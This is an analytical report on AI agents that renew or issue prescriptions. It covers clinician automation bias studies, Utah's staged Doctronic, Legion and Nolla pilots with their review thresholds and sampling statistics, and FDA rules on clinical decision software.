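Reviewing cases in order of arrival would be dangerous. A woman on lisinopril whose face is swelling needs emergency care, and the agent should tell her so at once instead of placing her in the queue. A man on apixaban with repeated nosebleeds needs a clinician the same day. The 81-year-old can wait, as long as someone decides before the tablets run out. If the deadline approaches and nobody has opened the case, the system should pass it to a second clinician. The patient also needs to know when to expect an answer and whom to call if symptoms appear.

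A bridging supply is a few days' worth of the current drug that covers the wait. Providing one is a prescribing decision, so the dosing policy needs a rule for it. A week of apixaban at 5 mg would, at worst, give the 81-year-old twice the label dose for seven days, whereas a week without it would leave the patient unprotected against stroke. Most clinicians would probably provide the supply, but probably not to someone who has just reported bleeding, so the rule has to depend on the reason for escalation.

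Bridging supplies also need a cumulative limit, because four one-week supplies add up to a month's renewal that no clinician approved. Utah's emergency refill by a pharmacist can serve as a bridge, but 30 days is long enough that the patient and clinician may forget the blood test.

### What prescribers say they want

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, three quarters of them physicians, about agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported this for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, 5% or less supported it and more than 83% opposed it.

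The survey's main result is that 67.4% of respondents would not permit AI agents to prescribe without "calibrated confidence-based escalation". This was the strongest answer available, so people who reject AI prescribing under any conditions probably chose it too. The definition respondents read described an agent that halts when its confidence falls below a threshold but did not explain calibration, so the result is clearer evidence of demand for escalation than for calibration.

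Respondents did rate the two agents differently on a second question. On a scale where 3 means "as safe as an agent with no escalation at all", they gave the calibrated agent 3.71 on average and the uncalibrated one 2.06. They apparently thought unreliable escalation was less safe than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked what the screen should show when an agent escalates. In the first scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not favour any of them (aleatoric uncertainty). 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. In the second scenario, the agent had rarely seen such a patient in training (epistemic uncertainty). Only 36.9% wanted the summary, and 46.9% wanted only the data. The researchers favour hiding the recommendation in the second scenario, because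 the model has no sound basis for one and a clinician might follow it anyway. To do this, an agent has to recognise which kind of uncertainty it faces, and real patients often present both.

The last questions described a serious drug reaction, and respondents rated each party's responsibility for it from 0 to 5. In all four versions of the story, they assigned more to organisations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed with its choice. Patients were rated least responsible, even though they had consented. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the agent's uncertainty, but respondents rated a hypothetical clinician's responsibility rather than their own. In the free comments, some respondents refused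 to use AI if they would be blamed.

Most of the respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for US prescribers in general. Physicians in China were more receptive. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 of them. They found that 78% expected to be ready to adopt drug-prescribing AI within five years, and 55% named the decision to continue a current treatment as a good place to start. The team also developed the daGOAT transplant model. Unlike the American survey, theirs did not rule out a doctor's approval. When the Chinese physicians had to choose, 66% valued their own autonomy above the AI's effectiveness, so the two groups may disagree less than the headline figures suggest.

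### Do the safeguards remove the autonomy?

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent with their safeguards would resemble a heavily supervised support tool more than an autonomous agent. The safeguards are calibrated escalation, a display that depends on the type of uncertainty, and a record of the reasoning behind each decision.

That depends on how many cases the agent has to escalate, and for low-risk renewals the argument is too strong. In the previous section's example, the agent escalated 2,075 of 10,000 requests and handled the other 79% alone. Utah's agent escalated 28%, so it would handle 72% alone if physicians stopped reviewing every case. The other two safeguards restrict the agent even less, because the display matters only after an escalation and clinicians can read the reasoning record after the order has gone out.

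The argument is more convincing for new prescriptions and high-risk drugs. An agent handling these would have to escalate almost every decision to a clinician, because current confidence scores cannot show that a risk is very low.

The paper also argues that an agent with prescribing authority needs some auditable signal of uncertainty each time it acts, in response to the objection that a narrow scope and cautious design could make an agent safe without a confidence estimate for every decision. Fixed triggers provide much of this signal for a simple renewal. Under the apixaban policy, for example, the agent escalates when a fact is missing and records which line of the policy it applied, without estimating any probability.

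### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

All these safeguards depend on clinicians stopping a bad order when they see one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI*, tested whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

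| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Half of the recommendations to the group given flawed advice were wrong, a far higher error rate than a usable prescribing agent would have. Rarer errors might do less damage overall but be harder to notice, because clinicians would have more reason to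 trust the agent.

An older experiment is closer to prescribing. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students in Australia prescribe from lists that each contained one dangerous drug or dose. The students missed 49% of the errors without software checks and 8% with correct alerts. When the software gave no alert for the real error and flagged a safe drug instead, they missed 78%, although the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should check the drug reference.

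False warnings also did harm, as the students left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases that had one. Most escalated renewals are safe, so wrongly stopping even a small share of them could cancel out the benefit of the review. If reviewers stopped 5% of the 1,980 safe renewals in the example, 99 patients would lose a drug they needed, compared with 76 unsafe renewals caught. The real rate should be much lower than 64%, because an escalation for a missing blood test is a weaker signal than an alert that a drug is dangerous.

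Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Other results are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so 12 of 120, or 10%, is a better measure of how well the pathologists reviewed its predictions.

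Supporting evidence in a handover may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a citation appeared to support the AI's answer, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, down from 92%). Kumar and Jha's requirement that every recommended dose cite a source could therefore make a wrong dose harder to catch.

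Warnings about the AI's reliability can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked. A green light on a case that all three models misjudged could also make physicians more likely to accept an error.

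### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi and colleagues tested the whole process of handover and review. Their system, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE, asks patients about their symptoms but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. It writes a note and a draft message for a physician, who edits them and decides whether to send the message.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each one, AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant separately questioned the patient under the same restriction. Twenty primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed the results without knowing who had questioned the patient.

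The reviewers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the combined result of AMIE and its reviewer well in 68.3% of scenarios, compared with 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35.0% for the early-career physicians.

In 93.3% of AMIE's scenarios, the reviewers' edits did not improve the diagnosis, and in 21.7% they made it worse. The independent physicians also judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios. But reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented, and their edits improved the follow-up plans.

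Several things may explain the weak results. The reviewers had no training for this task, and they and the independent physicians may have wanted different things from a note. AMIE's diagnoses were also good to begin with, so edits could worsen them more than improve them. The comparison between AMIE and clinicians deserves less weight than the findings on review, because none of the human groups normally works this way and all the researchers were Google employees except one at Harvard.

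Reviewing took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. AMIE's notes were longer than the clinicians', which slowed reviewers down. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) reports that reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

Google later tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), supervisors watched 100 patients' conversations live and did not have to stop any of them. With 100 conversations, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as 3%.

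### 138 hours of review

At four minutes each, the example's 2,075 escalations per 10,000 requests would take one clinician about 138 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Reviewing every request would take 667 hours, while a trigger with 95% specificity would reduce review time to 39 hours. The four-minute figure is an assumption, and it leaves little time to call a patient or follow up with a laboratory.

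If reviewers catch 76 of the 95 unsafe cases, they spend about 1.8 hours on review for each one they catch. Halving the time per review to two minutes would save 69 hours. But if reviewers then missed 50% of unsafe cases instead of 20%, about 28 more unsafe renewals would go ahead, or about one for every two and a half hours saved.

Nobody knows whether haste has an effect that large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seemed to make their errors larger. Interruptions did not make students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment more prone to automation bias. Neither experiment resembles the third hour of reviewing a queue in which 95% of cases are harmless, when alert fatigue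 may matter more than time pressure.

Staffing also affects how much reviewers rush. A clinician who averages four minutes per case can clear 15 an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1 ÷ (15 − arrivals per hour) hours. At 12 arrivals an hour, the average is 20 minutes. At 14 it is an hour, and at 15 the queue keeps growing. Reviewers therefore need spare time in their schedules, even if it looks wasteful.

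Some of the work does not need a physician. If many escalations are for missing creatinine results, the system can request the test under a standing order, then send the clinician a complete case. Pharmacists could review other escalations. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (2026) argues that pharmacists should oversee AI medication decisions because current evidence does not justify autonomous prescribing.

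### Measuring how well clinicians review

An approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are doing their job, because a clinician who approves 95% of cases may have checked each one carefully or read none of them. Yet some methods for choosing an escalation policy, such as the one in *READY or Not* (2026), require a figure for how effective human review is, which health systems can measure instead of assuming.

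One way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some. *Trust or Verify?*, a protocol by Qazi and colleagues, does this and has blinded assessors score the physicians' answers with a rubric designed to detect uncritical acceptance. In a live queue, a health system could insert invented cases with known dangers, such as a lisinopril renewal with a high potassium result, and count how many the reviewers approve. The software would have to stop these orders from reaching a pharmacy. Some of the invented cases should be safe, to measure how often reviewers stop a drug without good reason.

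Planting 100 unsafe cases in the queue would add less than seven hours of review. If clinicians missed 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%. That is precise enough to improve the threshold calculation, but it gives little information about individual clinicians. One who missed 2 out of 10 could have a true miss rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. Planted cases may also make reviewers more alert, which is good for patients but makes the measured miss rate lower than it would be without the tests.

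Planted errors test only for dangers that someone thought to plant. A blinded second review, in which another clinician judges a sample of the same cases without seeing the first one's decisions, can find others. The overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many unsafe cases both missed. Suppose each finds 40 unsafe cases and 32 of them are the same. The second clinician found 32 of the first one's 40, or 80%. If the second clinician also found 80% of all the unsafe cases, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together they found 48, so both missed about 2.

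This estimate assumes that the two clinicians make their mistakes independently. If both read "no painkillers" in the handover when the patient said she had gone back to ibuprofen, both will miss the problem and the estimate will be too low. For at least part of the sample, the second reviewer should therefore work from the original conversation and records, without the agent's summary.

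## Granting autonomy in stages: Utah's prescription pilots

Utah tests prescribing agents on real patients through regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that suspend specific state rules for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Federal law still applies. In each pilot, physicians check every decision at first and gradually check less, with each new stage allowed only if the results of the previous one justify it.

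The first agreement, with the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* lets the agent authorise renewals itself. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state's licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

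### One renewal, from login to pharmacy

Lisinopril is on Doctronic's formulary, so the 67-year-old woman who takes 20 mg a day could use the service. She would open a free account, and an outside company would verify her identity, which stops anyone from collecting extra tablets through a second account.

She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it can't read the label or match the name, it tells her it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. It doesn't alert a clinician unless she asks for one.

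Next, the system searches the Surescripts database for a newer prescription. If a hospital has since prescribed 10 mg, her case goes to a physician. If the hospital told her to stop the drug, there may be no newer prescription, and only her answers can reveal the change.

The agent then asks about eight things:

- the drug's name, dose, frequency and route
- the condition it treats
- whether it is working
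- side effects
- other drugs and supplements that might interact with it
- recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the monitoring tests she needs
- allergies
- symptoms related to the drug or the condition

These cover most of what a careful prescriber would want to know. But her creatinine result would be more useful than the fact that she has had a blood test, and no item directly covers whether she takes the tablets.

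If the agent finds the renewal appropriate, it sends an order for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew a controlled substance or any other drug outside the formulary. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician.

Her case can reach a physician in three ways:

- **Automatically**, when the case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when her condition suggests a problem with the drug.
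- **At her request**, at any point.
- **Through the pharmacist**, who can send any of the agent's renewals to a Doctronic physician.

The agreement does not specify the "predetermined safety thresholds" that determine when a case is too complex. Once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only person who sees an order before the patient takes the drug.

### How physicians step back

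Under the signed agreement, a Utah physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent sends renewals itself and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ from the agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, described the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case at that stage.

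An amendment has since brought the first stage close to Becker's version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the Office approves.

This is an improvement, because under the old rule Doctronic could have qualified to renew blood thinners after 250 statin renewals. But it may not go far enough, because the original formulary puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. If the new groups follow those classes, Doctronic could qualify to renew apixaban after 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin.

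The amendment also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 250 prescriptions came from 125 patients, the reviewers would have seen only 125 medical histories. One patient's overlooked kidney disease could make several of those renewals unsafe.

### The first five months

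In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate based on the information the agent had gathered.

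The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases. These patients got a telehealth appointment, according to the data sheet quoted by Human Progress. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. At these rates, 250 cases would include 180 recommended renewals and 70 escalations. The first physician would have questioned about 16 of the renewals, and about 5 would have satisfied neither physician. About 22 of the escalations would have been overly cautious.

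The 91% agreement rate from the first review is more informative than the rate after the second. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of recommendations.

State officials attribute much of the disagreement to ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. The second reviews partly support this, because the second physician sided with the agent about two thirds of the time. But the second physician also questioned about a third of the renewals that the first had questioned, compared with the roughly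 9% expected if doctors had raised questions at random. Some of these renewals were therefore probably questionable, unless knowing that a colleague had objected influenced the second physicians.

Few of the disagreements seem to have involved serious danger. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's risk ratings for the disputed cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The company has so far supplied both the reviewers and the risk ratings, but the state has now started an independent evaluation.

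The results also show that a company's earlier tests may reveal little about a new task. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Both founders were among the study's authors. That study tested decisions about how to treat new complaints. Doctronic's own physicians agreed with its AI much less often when the task was to judge whether a three-year-old prescription was still suitable.

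### What a clean sample proves

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers drugs such as SSRIs for depression and anxiety. According to a briefing on the agreement from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the agent must have physicians' agreement on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and on over 99% of the next 1,000, which they review after release. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

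Legion's agent may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances. It must escalate at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks for a human.

An agreement rate above 98% across 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. If Legion's reviewers also count a request for more information as a disagreement, Doctronic would have failed this requirement with either 91% or 97%. Doctronic's original agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

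Legion's first threshold separates good agents from mediocre ones fairly well. An agent with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% about 13%.

Serious errors are rarer than disagreements, so they need larger samples. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

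(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.2%

(1 − p)¹²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.24%

After n cases without a serious error, an agent's true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. If the agent handles 10,000 renewals a year, it could still make as many as about 120 serious errors a year after 250 such cases, or 24 after 1,250.

The second figure is just below the 0.25% threshold in the earlier worked example on escalation, but only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to 0.3%. The 1,250 cases also average fewer than seven per drug across about 190 drugs.

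The calculation also holds only if the agent stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have judged some escalations overly cautious. That would reduce needless delays for patients. But the earlier cases would have come from a more cautious version, so the state should arguably restart the count after any change that makes the agent approve more.

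Evidence accumulates slowly in the last stage. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians reviewed 5% of them, reviewing another 1,200 would take two years.

### Agreement and patient outcomes

An agreement rate measures how often a physician would make the same decision as the agent. In Utah, the physician judges the case on the information the agent collected. If the woman on lisinopril doesn't mention her ibuprofen, the agent recommends the renewal, the physician agrees, and the case counts as a success even if her kidneys later fail.

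Every disagreement also lowers the rate by the same amount, whether the physician wants a repeat cholesterol test or spots a dangerous interaction. Some disagreements may also be the physician's mistake.

Measuring outcomes means following patients after the renewal to see whether they took the drug and whether it controlled their condition or harmed them. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with high potassium may never tell the company that renewed her prescription, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

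In the same three-month update, the Office said that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit either, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later stages. It had received anecdotes about help in several languages, round-the-clock service and more thorough medical histories.

The pilots are too small to detect a modest increase in serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of patients with ordinary renewals have a serious event within 90 days, and the agent raises this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Benefits could be much easier to detect. If the share of patients who get their tablets on time rose from, say, 60% to 70%, about 350 patients per group would be enough. Utah could therefore test whether the service gets more patients their tablets on time, which is the main argument for it,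 long before it can determine whether the service increases rare harms.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may spend months or years on an outdated treatment.

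Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said officials had in effect told the board that the pilot was going ahead and that the board had no say. He was speaking for himself in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The department replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also said the board should have agreed on its recommendation in a public meeting.

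The reply is convincing about the first stage, because a patient is probably no worse off when a physician has approved the renewal than when a busy clinician clears the request from a queue. It is less convincing about the later stages, where the board's argument is strongest, because the state could only promise that Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before advancing.

The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe and effective. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the Office that renewal often requires individual judgement and that the state could not safely treat it as low-risk administrative work.

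The state has since given the board a larger role, though the board still cannot veto a pilot. Board members now have a working group that discusses pilot proposals with the Office, and outside evaluators will also vet new ones.

### Health records and malpractice disclaimers

Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record before renewing a drug. It set out three options:

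- **Require it.** Doctronic could renew only if it obtained the record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend sharing the record, or else a free appointment, on the first or second visit. Patients could decline both, and Doctronic would record why.
- **Change nothing.**

The Office chose to encourage patients to share their full medical records rather than require it. It argued that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also renew prescriptions without one, and that patients' reasons for declining would be useful data.

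The first argument is weak. According to the memorandum itself, creatinine results matter for metformin and for blood pressure drugs that the kidneys clear, and the formulary includes both metformin and lisinopril. The Office also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. That review ends after the first stage, and the missing information will then matter more.

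The Office's worry about access is reasonable, since many Utah adults have no primary care provider. But under the strict option, a patient without a record could still have used the service after one free appointment, so the rule would mainly have excluded people who refused the appointment. A narrower rule could have required recent results only for drugs like metformin and lisinopril, for which kidney function can change the decision.

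The memorandum was firmer on liability. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and, for renewals under the pilot, removing the denial and the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement and should face the same liability as anyone else who does.

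It is less clear how much of the memorandum has become binding. In its slides for the board, the state lists better record requirements and clearer liability terms among the pilot's "enhancements". The Office says in its FAQ that companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But the only contract changes the FAQ lists for Doctronic are the new rule for leaving the first stage and the removal of two drugs, flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. It does not list the record condition or the other drug-specific safeguards.

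### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah began to let AI write new prescriptions as well as renew existing ones. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports the start of a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose agent diagnoses mild to moderate acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels for it. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer a medical questionnaire and upload photographs of their face. The agent scores the acne's severity and picks a treatment from a fixed list that includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid.

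The agent may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. Hard-stop rules exclude minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* also lists people with weakened immune systems as excluded.

The three pilots compare as follows:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
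| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and refill acne creams and gels |
| Physicians approve before release | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians per case |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 or 500 patients |
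| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

Press accounts differ on the size of Nolla's second stage. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives 400 cases, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives 500 patients. The 500 may be the total for the first two stages.

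Nolla's agent needs a lower agreement rate than Legion's, although starting a drug is usually riskier than continuing one. The difference is defensible because a wrong decision about an antidepressant can do serious harm, which a poorly chosen acne cream rarely does. Having two physicians review each case independently also shows how often doctors disagree, which Doctronic's reviews could not measure properly.

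Meeting the ban on missed hard stops proves little unless enough patients trigger one. If 10 of the first 100 patients had an excluding condition and the agent caught all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The state could get better evidence by adding fictional patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, which is only just above the threshold. Its weekly check-ins may be more valuable than the agreement rate, because acne is visible and the company can compare photographs over time to see whether the treatment worked. Nolla must report serious adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and after such an event a physician must again approve every prescription.

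The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla's parent company also corrects a flaw in the timing of Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic's 12 months began at signing in October 2025, although the service reached the public only around January. Under the Nolla agreement, the 12 months begin when patients can first use the product.

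### The pilots in December 2026

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage about seven months after launch, although in July the company had expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's original term ended in late October 2026. The Office can extend it by up to 12 months, but not automatically. By early December, there appears to have been no public announcement of an extension or of any medication group entering the second stage. A third prescription-renewal pilot, by August AI, had not begun by early October.

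Without an extension, Doctronic would have owed the state a final report by late November, covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

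## United States law: device review, prescribing authority and liability

Utah's agreements suspend only state rules, so each pilot must still comply with federal law. Device law determines whether FDA must review the software before patients use it. Prescribing law determines whose authorisation a pharmacist may accept, and liability law determines who pays if a renewal harms the patient. An agent can comply with one of these and violate another. For example, software that a state allows to prescribe may still need FDA review as a device, and FDA clearance would not itself authorise the software to prescribe.

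### When dosing software is a medical device

Software intended to diagnose or treat disease is generally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance on this exemption, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a stream of sensor readings.
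- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

An agent that sends a lisinopril renewal without prior approval fails the last two conditions, because it makes the decision instead of recommending one and no professional reviews the basis for that decision before the order goes out. A later audit doesn't change this, because the patient may already be taking the tablets. FDA also treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device.

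In the table, the first four rows are FDA's own examples, and the last two apply its reasoning to agents like those in Utah.

| Software | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a physician | Exempt if the physician can check the basis | Offers options based on the patient's records |
| Warns a physician prescribing digoxin, a heart drug, that potassium is low | Exempt on the same condition | Flags a known danger |
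| Recommends one antibiotic for a physician to consider | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is appropriate | The physician still decides |
| Calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose | Device | Advises a patient on an urgent decision |
| Scores acne from a photograph and picks a cream | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Sends a lisinopril renewal itself | Device | No professional reviews the basis first |

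By this reasoning, Nolla's acne agent is a device even while two physicians approve every prescription, because FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images.

The 2026 guidance is the first to show leniency towards single recommendations. This could help a tool that prepares renewals for a physician to sign, since "continue 20 mg" is often the only sensible option. It would not help an agent that also advises the patient. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

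Titration tools are harder to classify. FDA treats one laboratory result as medical information and continuous glucose readings as a pattern, with a continuum in between. Twelve home blood pressure readings over two weeks could count as either. However, FDA's list of devices includes software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily readings, because its output is specific and time-critical.

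A weakness of the independent review condition is that it depends on what the software is intended to let a professional do rather than on what professionals do in practice. FDA recognises automation bias and so excludes urgent decisions from the exemption, because they leave too little time for review. But a physician with a hundred non-urgent renewals to review may have just as little time for each one, and the software could still qualify if it displays its reasoning.

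### Routes to market

A company whose software is a device usually has three routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance** requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. FDA writes requirements for the new category, as it did for glucose controllers.
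- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices. The company has to prove safety and effectiveness directly, normally with clinical trials.

UpDoc sought clearance for its insulin product through the 510(k) pathway. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both reports may be correct if the product was not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive did not count its language model because fixed rules set the dose.

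An agent that decides by itself whether to renew prescriptions for dozens of drugs has no obvious equivalent among cleared devices, so it would probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval. Before that, a company can test it on patients under an investigational device exemption, as the ADVOCATE teams can.

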